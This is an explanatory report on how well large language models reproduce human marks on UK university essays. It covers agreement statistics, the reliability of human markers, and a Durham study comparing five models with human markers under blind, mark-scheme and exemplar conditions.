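# Language models as expert markers of university essays: agreement with human marks, ranking and small samples

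## What does it mean for a language model to reproduce human essay marks?

Automated essay scoring uses a computer to give an essay the mark that a human reader would give it. American testing organisations have used purpose-built programs for this since the late 1990s. Since late 2022, researchers and lecturers have also tried large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They paste in an essay, instruct the model to mark it as an experienced examiner would, and get a number back.

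Researchers judge a model's mark by comparing it with the mark that human markers gave the same essay. A model could reproduce the human marks in several senses. Its average mark could match theirs, its marks could spread over the same range, each mark could be close to the human mark for that essay, or its marks could put the essays in the same order from best to worst. A model can easily have some of these properties without the others, so a university learns little about the rest from a study that reports only one.

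### One marking run

Physics students at Durham University write essays of about 300 words on the history and philosophy of their subject, covering topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had language models mark a set of essays of this kind, some written by students and some by AI. For each essay, their program sent the model two blocks of text. The first told the model to act as an expert university physics examiner, assess accuracy, relevance and quality of argument, and be strict about what earns credit. The second contained the question, the essay and the maximum mark of 20. The model returned one whole number in a fixed format that the program could read.

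Each script contains five essays, so five such numbers add up to a mark out of 100. One mark out of 20 equals five out of 100, which matches the steps of five that Durham's human markers used. The model returned only the number, without comments or working. The researchers asked for this so that they could compare the models on equal terms, since model suppliers handle intermediate reasoning in different ways.

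The expert-marker role is an instruction to mark as an experienced examiner would. Its wording varies little from study to study. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, used a line that began "You are an experienced [university name] examiner". They applied it to 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. These were much longer than the Durham essays, with averages ranging from 1,325 words at Cambridge to 1,730 at Manchester Metropolitan. They sent each assignment to the model in a separate call with no memory of the others, so a brilliant essay could not lower the next one's mark.

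The role alone gives the model no information about what kind of essay a particular department would give a 65. Researchers can add that information in several ways. One is a rubric, the written criteria for each grade. Corsi and colleagues tried no rubric, a condensed version with one line for each grade, and each university's full text. They also tried telling the model what share of past work had received each grade. In one of their conditions, Yeadon and colleagues added exemplars, which are already marked essays shown with their marks as a guide to the standard. Marking from instructions only, without exemplars or any training on local marks, is called zero-shot. Corsi and colleagues chose zero-shot marking because most staff who try these systems use them that way, and because with exemplars the results would also have depended on which exemplars were chosen.

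Then there is the scale. UK universities mark out of 100, but the range of marks in use is narrower and lumpier than that suggests. The degree bands are as follows:

| Band | Marks |
|---|---|
| First | 70 and above |
| Upper second (2:1) | 60–69 |
| Lower second (2:2) | 50–59 |
| Third | 40–49 |
| Fail | below 40 |

Many departments permit only certain marks within each band. At all three universities that Corsi and colleagues studied, a marker who has decided on a 2:1 can award only 62, 65 or 68. Cambridge and Nottingham permit 17 marks on the whole scale, and Manchester Metropolitan permits 32. Two markers who agree on a 2:1 but differ by a single step therefore differ by three marks. Ties are also common, which makes it harder to tell which of two essays a marker thought better.

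The reference mark, the human mark against which the model's mark is compared, can differ in meaning between studies. At Durham, five people marked every script independently and the researchers took the average. Corsi and colleagues had one mark for each assignment, the official one, after the university's usual checks. Averaging five marks reduces the effect of each marker's quirks, which remain in a single official mark unless the checks caught them.

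### From counting commas to general models

Attempts to reproduce human essay marks by computer date back to December 1964, when Ellis Page, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade with money from the College Entrance Examination Board. His 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, describes the method, which started with 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. At least four teachers judged each essay. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 measured thirty surface features, including the number of commas, prepositions and spelling errors and the average word length.

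Page knew that teachers do not award marks for countable features such as commas. The paper coins the word "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt vocabulary, and "prox" for something countable that tends to go along with it, such as the share of uncommon words. Multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of several quantities that best predicts another, turned the thirty counts into a predicted mark. The best single predictors were variation in word length, which had a correlation of 0.53 with the teachers' judgement, and average word length, with 0.51. The mark predicted from all thirty counts had a correlation of 0.71.

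That first figure overstates the method's accuracy, because a regression fits the essays used to build it better than it fits new ones. So Page took weights from one batch of 138 essays and used them to mark 138 others. He then published the correlations among five judges, four human and one computer, and invited readers to guess which was the computer. All ten correlations lay between 0.44 and 0.61, and Page concluded that the five were indistinguishable for practical purposes. The programs largely ignored word order, and shuffling an essay's sentences would leave most of the thirty counts unchanged.

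The next well-known system, e-rater, came from the Educational Testing Service, the American organisation behind many admissions tests. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025), in its review of the field, dates e-rater's first commercial use to February 1999. The second version measured features closer to those a teacher would recognise, though they were still proxies: grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organisation, development and vocabulary. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) explains that the organisation score counts how far an essay falls short of a five-paragraph model with an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion, so a fourth good point adds nothing to that score. On the Graduate Management Admission Test, for business schools, e-rater worked as a second rater beside a human one.

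Researchers turned to neural networks from about 2016, according to *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026). These networks learn how text relates to scores without anyone choosing the features by hand. Researchers later started with language models such as BERT, which had already learned general patterns of English, and trained them further on marked essays. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* that this still required human-scored essays and considerable technical skill, which limited the use of such systems mostly to researchers.

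Page's program, the early versions of e-rater and the trained networks all learned from human marks, typically on a few hundred essays answering the same question, before anyone tested them against human marks. This fitting more or less automatically sets the level of the machine's marks, because a regression gets the average right on the essays it was fitted to, even if it gets other things wrong. A general model used zero-shot has had no such fitting. It has to estimate where a given department's 2:1 begins, and it may well mark every essay too high or too low. It may still rank the essays well, but a single agreement figure can easily hide the difference between errors in level and errors in ranking.

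### Reliability, validity and order

In 1998 two University of Colorado researchers, Thomas Landauer and Darrell Laham, presented their essay-scoring program. Landauer told Education Week (1998) that it agreed with a human marker about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Laham also promoted its consistency, saying that the computer "doesn't ever have a bad day" and would always give the same essay the same grade.

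The claim that a language model reproduces human marks is a claim about reliability, which means that the same work receives the same mark when it is marked again or by a different marker. Validity, the harder requirement, means that the mark reflects the quality of the work. Marks can be perfectly reliable without being valid, as they would be if a program gave every essay 65.

Language models don't always give the same essay the same mark, and some are more consistent than others. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 165 assignments five times each, with the randomness setting at zero. Depending on the model, between 86.7% and 99.4% of assignments stayed in the same degree band all five times. Marks for short essays at Durham were less consistent. Yeadon and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, over 60 scripts six times, and no script got the same total every time. A script's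 total typically varied by about three marks out of 100.

The model's ranking of the scripts was much more stable from run to run than its total marks were. Its rankings correlated at about 0.85 between runs, but at only about 0.1 with the human ranking. This low correlation doesn't show that the model was wrong, because the human markers hardly agreed with one another either.

Agreement with human markers can only partly establish that a scoring system is valid. Attali and Burstein mention that a system that uses only the length of an essay can agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with each other. Longer essays tend to be better, so length predicts marks until students learn that it is being scored, but this does not make the system valid. Yeadon and colleagues therefore use "validity" to mean evidence that machine marks agree with the human reference, in level and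 in order. They do not take this as proof that either set of marks measures quality.

The same caution applies to the order in which markers rank essays. Rank agreement is how closely two markers' rankings of the same essays match, and a researcher can compute it from their marks. Rank validity is how closely a marker's ranking matches the real order of quality. It has to be inferred, usually from rank agreement with a trustworthy human ranking.

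The order in which a model ranks essays matters because universities use marks to sort students into degree bands and to decide who progresses to the next stage. Suppose a model marks every essay five points too low. Where thresholds are fixed, this does real damage, since a 72 becomes a 67 and a First becomes a 2:1. But an exams office that notices the error can correct it by adding five to every mark. If the model has instead placed a weak essay above a strong one, no adjustment that keeps higher marks higher will correct the order, and somebody has to read the essays again.

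### Five essays and four markers

Yeadon and colleagues give an example of five essays, A to E, with reference marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 out of 20. A marker gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 respectively. The average, the spread and the number of essays with each mark are unchanged, but the marker has ranked the essays in reverse order.

Three more imaginary markers show what each measure detects. The constant marker gives every essay 16. The harsh marker ranks the essays correctly but takes five marks off each one. The compressed marker also ranks them correctly but keeps its marks close to the middle. The figures in the table were calculated for this report.

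| Marker | Marks for A, B, C, D, E | Mean absolute error | Bias | Spearman's rho | Quadratic weighted kappa | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | 0 | −1 | −1 | below 0 |
| Constant | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.4 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 5.0 | −5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Compressed | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

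Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between machine mark and reference mark, ignoring its direction. For the reversed marker, the gaps are 8, 4, 0, 4 and 8, which average 4.8. Root mean squared error is a similar measure that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so one gap of ten counts for more than two gaps of five.

Bias is the average of machine mark minus reference mark, with the sign kept, so a negative figure means a harsh marker and a positive one a lenient marker. A marker can have zero bias and still get nearly every mark wrong. The reversed marker has a bias of zero because the eight marks too many for essay A cancel the eight too few for essay E.

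Spearman's rho throws the marks away and keeps only the ranks. Rank the essays by each marker's marks, take the difference d between the two ranks for each essay, and with n essays and no ties:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The reversed marker's rank differences are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Their squares sum to 40, so rho is 1 − 240/120 = −1, the lowest possible value. A rho of 0 means no relation between the two orders, and 1 means the same order. When marks tie, each tied essay gets the average of the ranks it shares, and rho is then the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. Since rho uses only ranks, the harsh marker scores a perfect 1, even though students would notice the low marks.

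Quadratic weighted kappa is the most common measure in research on language models as essay markers, according to Li and colleagues. It looks at closeness and order together and allows for luck. The calculation compares two averages:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every machine mark with every reference mark, as if someone had shuffled the essays. The harsh marker's squared gap is always 25 and the average across all pairings is 41, so kappa is 1 − 25/41, or 0.39. Squaring makes a gap of four steps count sixteen times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Li and colleagues use a conventional scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is good, but these labels do not establish whether the marks are fit for a university to use. Studies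 also define a step differently. In the table a step is a single mark, while Corsi and colleagues count positions in the list of marks that occur, so 62 and 65 are one step apart.

The intraclass correlation asks where the variation in a set of marks comes from. It divides the variation due to real differences between essays by the total, which also includes differences between markers and leftover noise:

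intraclass correlation = essays / (essays + markers + noise)

For the harsh marker and the reference, differences between essays contribute a variance of 10, and the difference between the two markers' averages, 16 and 11, contributes 12.5. There is no noise, because the gap is the same for every essay. The result is 10/22.5, or 0.44. This version of the measure counts a difference in severity against the markers. Other versions ignore it and would give the harsh marker a 1, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which version each one used. Researchers apply the measure to several humans, to a human and a machine, or to repeated runs of one machine, and in the last case it measures only reliability. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested scored between 0.968 and 0.999 on their own repeated marks.

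The constant marker, which doesn't read the essays, has a mean absolute error of 2.4, half that of the reversed marker. Ranking it above the reversed marker is perhaps fair. But mean absolute error alone also ranks it above the harsh marker, which has an error of 5 but put all five essays in exactly the right order.

A marker that gives every essay the average mark gets a smaller error when human marks bunch together, as they do in UK universities. If marks follow a bell curve, its mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. With a standard deviation of 6 marks out of 100, that is an error of less than 5 marks without reading the essays. This error is the constant-mark baseline, and it should be reported alongside any marker's error. An error of 5 might be impressive for essays whose marks run from 30 to 90 but worthless if nearly all the marks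 are between 58 and 70. Either rho or kappa would reveal a constant marker, because rho is undefined when there is no order to compare and kappa is 0.

### Why weak essays seem to get too much

Several studies report that language models use a narrower spread of marks than human markers do, and the compressed marker represents this pattern. On the five essays, its standard deviation is half that of the reference. Corsi and colleagues report a version of kappa that is divided by the highest value the two sets of marks could reach. The compressed marker would score 1 on that version, because it puts the essays in the same order as the reference and differs only in spread.

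People often look for compression in a different way, by plotting machine marks against human marks and drawing the straight line that fits best. If the slope is less than 1, the machine seems to overmark weak essays and undermark strong ones. It is natural to conclude that the model is timid. Some of the time it is. But the slope mixes two things together, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge, and the formula shows how:

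slope = correlation × (standard deviation of machine marks / standard deviation of human marks)

The correlation here is Pearson's, computed on the marks instead of their ranks. For the compressed marker, the correlation is 1 and the ratio of spreads is 0.5, so the slope is 0.5 and all of the flattening comes from compression.

Suppose a second human replaces the machine, uses the same spread of marks as the first, and correlates with the first at 0.6. That correlation is at the upper end of the usual range for two judges of an essay, which Page and Nancy Petersen put at about 0.50 or 0.60, as Education Week (1995) reported. The ratio of spreads is now 1, so the slope is 0.6. If both markers average 62, essays that the first marker gave 72, a First, will get an average of 68 from the second, a 2:1. Essays that the first gave 52 will get an average of 56. The second marker therefore seems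 generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones.

The same pattern appears when the two markers are swapped. Essays that the second marker gave 72 got an average of 68 from the first, so each marker looks timid when measured against the other, though neither is. An essay at the top of one marker's list is there partly because it is good and partly because that marker happened to like it, and only its quality carries over to the other marker's judgement.

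Page's program would have shown the same thing for a related reason. A regression's predictions spread less than the marks they predict, by a factor equal to the correlation. With a correlation of 0.71, we calculate that the slope of predicted marks against human marks would be 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

This formula helps interpret the slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 that Corsi and colleagues found for the three models. Two assignments ten marks apart in the human marking were, on average, only two and a half to three marks apart in the machine's. A second human whose marks had the same spread and a correlation of 0.6 with the first's would have put them six apart, so a good part of the flattening would occur with a human marker too. The models' combined mark, a weighted average of the three, had a slope of 0.27 and a rho of about 0.47. If rho is close to the ordinary correlation, the formula implies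 that the spread of the combined marks was a little under 0.6 times that of the human marks. This is a rough calculation made for this report, but it shows that weak agreement and real compression both contributed to the low slopes.

The ratio of the machine's spread to the humans' is therefore a cleaner test for compression than the slope. Even a machine that doesn't compress should have a ratio somewhat below 1, because human marks contain noise, which widens their spread. Suppose two humans' marks correlate at 0.6 because each marker adds independent noise to the same underlying judgement. A machine that returned that judgement perfectly would have a standard deviation about 0.77 times theirs, the square root of 0.6. Corsi and colleagues measured ratios from 0.46 to 0.83 for single models, depending on the model and the university. On this assumption, noise in the human marks is enough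 to explain the top of that range but not the bottom.

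## How far do human markers agree with one another?

The calculation above assumes a correlation of 0.6 between two human markers, which is a reasonable middle value. Published correlations for university marking range from below zero to above 0.9, depending on the subject, the type of task and whether the second marker knew the first one's mark.

### The main studies

*A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005), written for England's National Assessment Agency, collects much of the older evidence. In the earliest university study it describes, from 1936, Hartog and Rhodes compared pairs of markers on history honours scripts. The correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.85 and averaged 0.44. For a 1969 National Union of Students report, five people gave marks out of 100 to essays by 50 candidates, each written over a three-hour exam. The marks for a single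 script differed by 19 on average, nearly two degree bands.

In 1990 Laming examined two years of marks from a university examination in which pairs of markers had worked without knowing each other's marks. In one year the correlations between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. In the other they ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and Laming concluded that marking this imprecise could not support the degree classes awarded. Corsi and colleagues use Laming's study as a benchmark for their machine marks but quote only the better year. Including the worse year lowers the bottom of the human range from 0.47 to 0.13, so a machine could fall within the range with a much lower correlation.

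Dracup's 1997 study of a psychology degree was more encouraging. In compulsory units, with all of a unit's assessments combined, first and second markers' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. Agreement was worse in optional units with few students, some of which showed no statistically significant correlation. But when Dracup averaged each student's marks across all units, the first markers' averages correlated with the second markers' at 0.93, because one marker's harshness on one paper was largely offset by another's generosity elsewhere. Degree classes can therefore be fairly dependable even though individual marks are not. Trials of machine marking usually test individual essays, so their results should not be compared with the figure for the whole degree.

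Newstead and Dennis (1994) asked 14 experienced psychology examiners, all external examiners on other courses, to mark the same six undergraduate scripts. Brooks (2004), in *Double Marking Revisited*, reports the study's most extreme result, an essay that one examiner gave 85, an excellent First, and another gave 50, on the border between a 2:2 and a Third. This is the widest gap among 14 examiners, so two picked at random would usually be closer. Six scripts are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

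Agreement is much higher where answers are more tightly structured. Meadows and Billington report studies from the 1970s in which different markers' scores for physics and electronic engineering examinations usually correlated at 0.9 or above. The subject alone does not explain this, since the Durham markers showed near-zero agreement on physics essays in 2026.

In *Exploring the Value of Double Marking in Dissertation Assessments*, Steele and Shaw (2022) analysed 3,456 section grades that 36 markers gave to dissertations by 288 sport and exercise science students at a UK university. First and second markers agreed poorly on the grades, but agreement improved when Steele and Shaw used a statistical model to estimate each student's underlying ability from all the section grades together. The markers may have had similar opinions of the students but used the grade scale differently. Pooling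 several grades should also improve agreement somewhat on its own.

### Why experienced markers differ

Corsi and colleagues cite 2016 work by Bloxham and colleagues showing that experienced assessors interpret and apply the same written criteria differently. Bloxham (2009) points out in *Marking and moderation in the UK* that words such as "appropriate" and "sound" mean little to a marker who does not already share a framework with colleagues. Experienced markers also form habits that they apply regardless of the guidance.

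Gibbs (2016), in *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement*, describes a department where several internal and external markers re-marked final-year projects from two years, a decade apart. The averages and spread of marks were very similar, and standards seemed to have held steady. But the markers ranked the students in very different orders. Gibbs then asked them to rate the projects on separate criteria. Some markers' marks followed their ratings for academic content, such as the use of current theory, while others' followed their ratings for writing and referencing. Gibbs gives no correlations or sample sizes, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. It does show that human markers can produce plausible averages with an unreliable ranking, which is also a concern about machine marking.

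Markers also disagree with themselves. Meadows and Billington describe a Californian study in which readers scored the same two essays twice, a year apart, among a very large batch and without being told of the repeat. They gave an essay the same score both times in only 20% of cases, on a six-point scale.

### What moderation does to the final mark

UK universities check marks before releasing them, a process called moderation. Sometimes a second person marks every piece of work. Perhaps more often, the second marker reads only a sample and decides whether the first marker's standard is right. Under the University of York's *UG Handbook*, the first marker's grades stand if the second marker approves, so an essay outside the sample gets its official mark from one person. Bloxham objects that a department can judge the rest of the marks from a check of 10% or 20% of the work only if the first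 marker was consistent throughout, which is itself in doubt.

For final-year literature surveys at York, two people mark independently and then agree a mark. According to the handbook, they should add additional commentary if their marks differ by ten or more and fall in different degree classes, or if only one mark is a pass. Suppose one marker gives 65, the other gives 58, and they settle on 62. They disagreed about whether the work was a 2:1, but the gap is too small to require additional commentary. A researcher who receives only the agreed marks can't distinguish this case from one where both markers gave 62 from the start.

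Marks also vary less once two markers have agreed on them. Across nearly 400 projects in *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects*, the standard deviation was 2.48 for supervisors' marks, 2.40 for second markers' marks and 2.06 for the final marks. If the final marks were simple averages of the two markers' marks, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.43 between them. That estimate, calculated for this report, is rough because the supervisors also marked the students' performance during the project. Anyone testing whether a machine compresses marks needs to know whether the human marks used for comparison are individual or agreed, since agreed marks are already somewhat compressed.

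High agreement between first and second markers can also be misleading. Bloxham discusses how second markers tend to move towards a first mark they can see, especially one from a senior colleague. This raises the correlation without adding independent evidence. Blind marking prevents this but may encourage what Bloxham, following Hornby, calls defensive marking, in which tutors give average grades to be safe.

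A study with only one official mark for each essay can't measure how far human markers would have agreed on those essays, so Corsi and colleagues had to take their human benchmarks from older work by Laming, Dracup and others.

### The limit set by noisy reference marks

Classical test theory, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work in the early 1900s, treats an observed mark as a true score plus an error:

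X = T + E

Here T is the average mark the essay would get if infinitely many suitable markers marked it, and E is the difference between this marker's mark and T. The reliability of the marks is the share of their variance that comes from T. If two markers make independent errors of similar size, the correlation between their marks equals this reliability, so we can estimate it from double marking.

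Now let M be the machine's mark. If the human marker's error is unrelated to M, it contributes nothing to the tendency of M and X to rise and fall together. But it does widen the spread of X, and a correlation divides by that spread. So:

correlation of M with X = correlation of M with T × (standard deviation of T / standard deviation of X)

The ratio in brackets is the square root of the reliability, which gives the general rule:

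expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the reference marks)

Suppose single markers correlate with one another at 0.6. A judge whose marks matched T exactly would then have an expected correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with any one of them. The shortfall of 0.23 comes from noise in the human marker's marks, so improving the machine would not remove it.

The perfect judge still agrees with each human better than the humans agree with each other, because only the human's marks are noisy in that comparison. Published correlations between human markers are therefore a benchmark for a machine but not a ceiling, although Corsi and colleagues describe them as both. In this example, a machine that correlates with one marker at 0.6 has done as well as a second human would, and can still improve.

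Averaging several markers raises the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k markers when single markers correlate at r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two markers correlate at 0.6, the reliability of their average is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. The square root of 0.75 is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would correlate with their average at about 0.87. The table, calculated for this report, gives this maximum correlation for other cases.

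| Markers averaged | Single markers correlate at 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Adding a second marker improves reliability more than adding any later one, as Lucas found in 1971 when six examiners marked 44 biology scripts. Meadows and Billington report an earlier trial, also with biology essays, in which four teachers' marks on 290 scripts correlated at 0.64 and the sums of two teachers' marks correlated at 0.84 on average. The formula's prediction for the sums is 0.78, which is slightly too low. It assumes that all markers have errors of equal size, which is not true of real markers.

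A researcher can also estimate a marker's correlation with the true scores by dividing its observed correlation by the square root of the human marks' reliability. The combined machine mark in Corsi and colleagues' study had a rank correlation of about 0.47 with the official marks. Its correlation with the true scores would be about 0.50 if the official marks had a reliability of 0.9, 0.61 if the reliability were 0.6, and 0.86 if it were 0.3. Without a second human mark on each essay, nobody can tell whether the machine is a mediocre marker or a very good one.

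All of this assumes that the machine's errors are independent of the human's. If both overrate fluent prose, their marks will correlate more strongly than the accuracy of their judgement warrants. If every human marker has this bias, it becomes part of T, because this theory defines a true score as the consensus of markers, and a machine could then match T perfectly while still misjudging the essays.

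### Inconsistent markers or similar essays

A low correlation between two markers can mean that they mark erratically, or that the essays are so alike in quality that even careful markers can't separate them. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences in quality, so it falls when marking errors grow or those differences shrink. Meadows and Billington give the example of an IQ test, which distinguishes between randomly chosen adults more reliably than between rocket scientists.

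The effect is large at the spreads found in UK universities. In Corsi and colleagues' data, the official marks had a standard deviation of 11.2 at Manchester Metropolitan and 6.8 at Nottingham. If markers' errors had a standard deviation of 5 marks at both universities, two markers would typically differ by between five and six marks at either place. Yet their correlation would be about 0.80 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.46 at Nottingham. A department with uniformly decent essays can therefore have a low correlation between markers even when they mark carefully. The correlations in this example were calculated for this report, and the 5 is invented.

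The size of the gaps between markers helps to separate the two explanations. Similar essays lower the correlation but do not push marks apart, so the 19-mark gaps in the 1969 study must be due largely to the marking. Small gaps with a low correlation suggest similar essays, or markers who all stay close to the middle of the scale. Meadows and Billington mention a case in which two judges agreed 96% of the time and still correlated at only 0.39. They also describe the standard error of measurement, which estimates the typical error in marks and does not depend on how varied the essays are:

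standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the marks × √(1 − reliability)

In the example above, it is 5 marks for both universities. The correlations alone can't explain Laming's worse year, and an essay trial that reports only a correlation between its human markers has the same problem.

### Are human marks a fair standard for machines?

Some researchers use a single human mark as a proxy for an essay's underlying quality. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) did so in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, which compared ChatGPT's marks for 50 bioscience essays with those of the original markers, one academic for each essay. On the evidence above, that proxy is weak for any one essay. When ChatGPT and the academic disagree, either could be wrong, and a second academic might well have given a mark closer to ChatGPT's.

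Gibbs defends human marks on grounds that do not depend on their reliability. Gibbs argues that blind studies make marking look worse than it is in practice, because colleagues normally discuss examples and bring their standards together over years. New markers' standards tend to differ from their colleagues' until they have done this. Detailed marking schemes do not solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide what the right answer is, and a rigid scheme gives no credit for a good answer that its writer did not foresee. If quality in an essay is whatever a community of experts recognises as quality, a machine's marks can only be compared with those experts' marks.

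The argument is persuasive about where standards come from, but it supports a group's shared judgement more than an individual member's mark. There is also less evidence that discussion helps than Gibbs suggests. Meadows and Billington describe an experiment in which meetings to discuss the mark scheme did not make school examiners' marking more reliable, although the examiners may already have shared a standard from years of similar work.

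Disagreement between markers may even be useful. Brooks recounts that Stephen Wiseman argued in 1949 for adding together the marks of four markers who were each self-consistent but did not necessarily agree with one another. Wiseman thought that experienced teachers notice different merits, so together they light up the essay with "beams from different angles". Cox replied in 1967 that averaging is just a way to get the same mark every time. Pilliner showed two years later that this criticism holds only when markers are each highly consistent but agree poorly with one another. If they agree reasonably well, the average reflects a real consensus and becomes more reliable as more markers are added.

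Pilliner's condition is a sensible test for a reference mark. Where independent markers agree at least moderately, their average is a fair standard for both the level and the order of a machine's marks. Where they barely agree, a university can still find out whether the machine is harsher or more lenient than its staff, because averages over many essays remain fairly stable, but it can't learn much about whether the machine ranks essays correctly. Yeadon and colleagues likewise write that an unreliable reference cannot support strong claims about ranking. Poor agreement among the humans can account for a machine's low correlation with their marks, but it provides no evidence that the machine ranks the essays well.

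## What happened when five models were told to act as expert university markers?

In the Durham study, Yeadon and colleagues had five language models mark essays and compared their marks with the averages of human markers. The models marked far too harshly without examples of marked work, but came close to the human averages when given some. Either way, their rankings of the essays had almost no relation to the human ranking. Another human marker's ranking would probably have been little closer, because the human markers barely agreed on which essays were better.

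### The essays and their human markers

The essays come from a Durham module called Physics in Society. Students have 48 hours to answer five questions, one of which asks whether there was a scientific revolution in 17th-century Europe. The five answers form one script, which receives one mark.

Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024) had collected the scripts and the human marks for *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, to find out whether markers could tell students' work from a machine's. Students wrote 30 of the 60 scripts before chatbots came into common use, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other 30. Both groups of essays averaged about 285 words.

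Five people with experience of the module marked all 60 scripts without knowing who had written them. They judged the five essays in each script together, scoring them out of 100 in steps of five on academic content, appreciation of the physics, grasp of the material, relevance to the question and style. The average of these scores was the script's mark.

Across all 300 marks, the average was 66.3, a 2:1, and the standard deviation was 6.1. Much of that spread came from differences between the markers. The harshest gave an average of about 62 and the most generous about 73, so a typical script would get a low 2:1 from one and a First from the other. On average, two markers' marks for the same script differed by 6.84 points.

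The markers agreed even less about how to rank the submissions. Spearman's rho between pairs of markers averaged 0.054, and the intraclass correlation for a single marker was 0.035. Yeadon, Agra and colleagues note that only one person marks each submission in the module itself.

### Three sets of instructions

The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google DeepMind, DeepSeek-V3.2 from the company of the same name and Grok 4.1 from xAI. Yeadon and colleagues chose them as the state of the art at the time. Each model marked the essays in three conditions:

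- In the blind condition, the model had the expert-marker role, the question and the essay, but no guidance on what a good answer contains.
- In the scheme condition, it also had the module's guidance, which covers course content and ideas that an answer might include. The human markers had used the same guidance.
- In the exemplar condition, it had the guidance and five scripts with their human marks.

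The researchers ranked the scripts by average human mark and chose those at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles as the exemplars. They dropped these five from the test, which left 55 scripts and 275 essays. They also computed a committee mark, the rounded average of the five models' marks.

Each human marker read all five essays and judged them as a set, whereas the models marked each essay out of 20 without access to the other four.

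### Closer marks, but no better order

Marking blind, the models gave an average of 52.4, nearly 14 marks below the human average and close to the bottom of the 2:2 band. Their marks also varied much more than the humans' did, with a standard deviation of 11.0. The instruction to be strict may partly explain the low marks, but the models responded to it very differently, with average errors of 9.6 marks for Grok and 25.1 for Gemini.

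The guidance made little difference. The average rose to 53.6, and the committee's error fell only from 13.4 to 12.9. GPT-5.2 and Claude came somewhat closer to the human marks, while Grok and DeepSeek moved further away.

With marked examples, the average mark rose to 64.0 and the standard deviation fell to 4.3. Every model's error fell by more than half, and the committee's fell to 3.2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) similarly reports that randomly chosen marked examples significantly reduced grading error across three datasets of short answers.

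| Marker | Error, blind | Error, exemplars | Rho, blind | Rho, scheme | Rho, exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 0.109 | 0.006 | −0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 0.154 | 0.049 | −0.016 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.1 | 3.4 | −0.013 | −0.103 | 0.112 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.091 | −0.049 | 0.016 |
| Grok 4.1 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 0.090 | −0.024 | 0.034 |
| Committee | 13.4 | 3.2 | 0.088 | −0.044 | 0.034 |

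The errors in the table are mean absolute errors in marks out of 100. Rho stayed near zero throughout. With only 55 scripts, each value has a margin of error of about ±0.25, and every confidence interval includes zero, so the small differences between conditions are not evidence that exemplars or guidance improved or worsened the ranking. Quadratic weighted kappa never rose above 0.091.

Random variation in the models' output does not explain the low values, since DeepSeek ranked the essays in much the same order from run to run. Its rankings correlated at 0.93 even when two companies hosted the model.

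Almost all of the committee's blind error came from harsh marking, since the models' average was 13.9 marks too low and the committee's average error was 13.4. Adding 14 marks to every script would have removed most of that error. The exemplars had roughly the same effect and also narrowed the spread.

### How would a sixth human have done?

To judge whether a rho of 0.09 is a failure, we need to know what a competent human would have scored against the same reference. No sixth person marked the scripts, but we can estimate that score from the published agreement between the five human markers. The estimate uses the two formulas for noisy reference marks given earlier and treats rho as an ordinary correlation.

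The reliability of the average of five markers, when single markers correlate at 0.054, is:

5 × 0.054 / (1 + 4 × 0.054) = 0.22

A single marker's expected correlation with the true scores is the square root of 0.054, or 0.23. The noise in the five-marker average then reduces this further:

0.23 × √0.22 = 0.11

So the marks of a sixth human, as good as the first five, would be expected to correlate with their average at only about 0.11. The blind models' correlations ranged from −0.013 to 0.154, and the committee's was 0.088. On this evidence, the blind models ranked the scripts about as poorly as another experienced marker would have.

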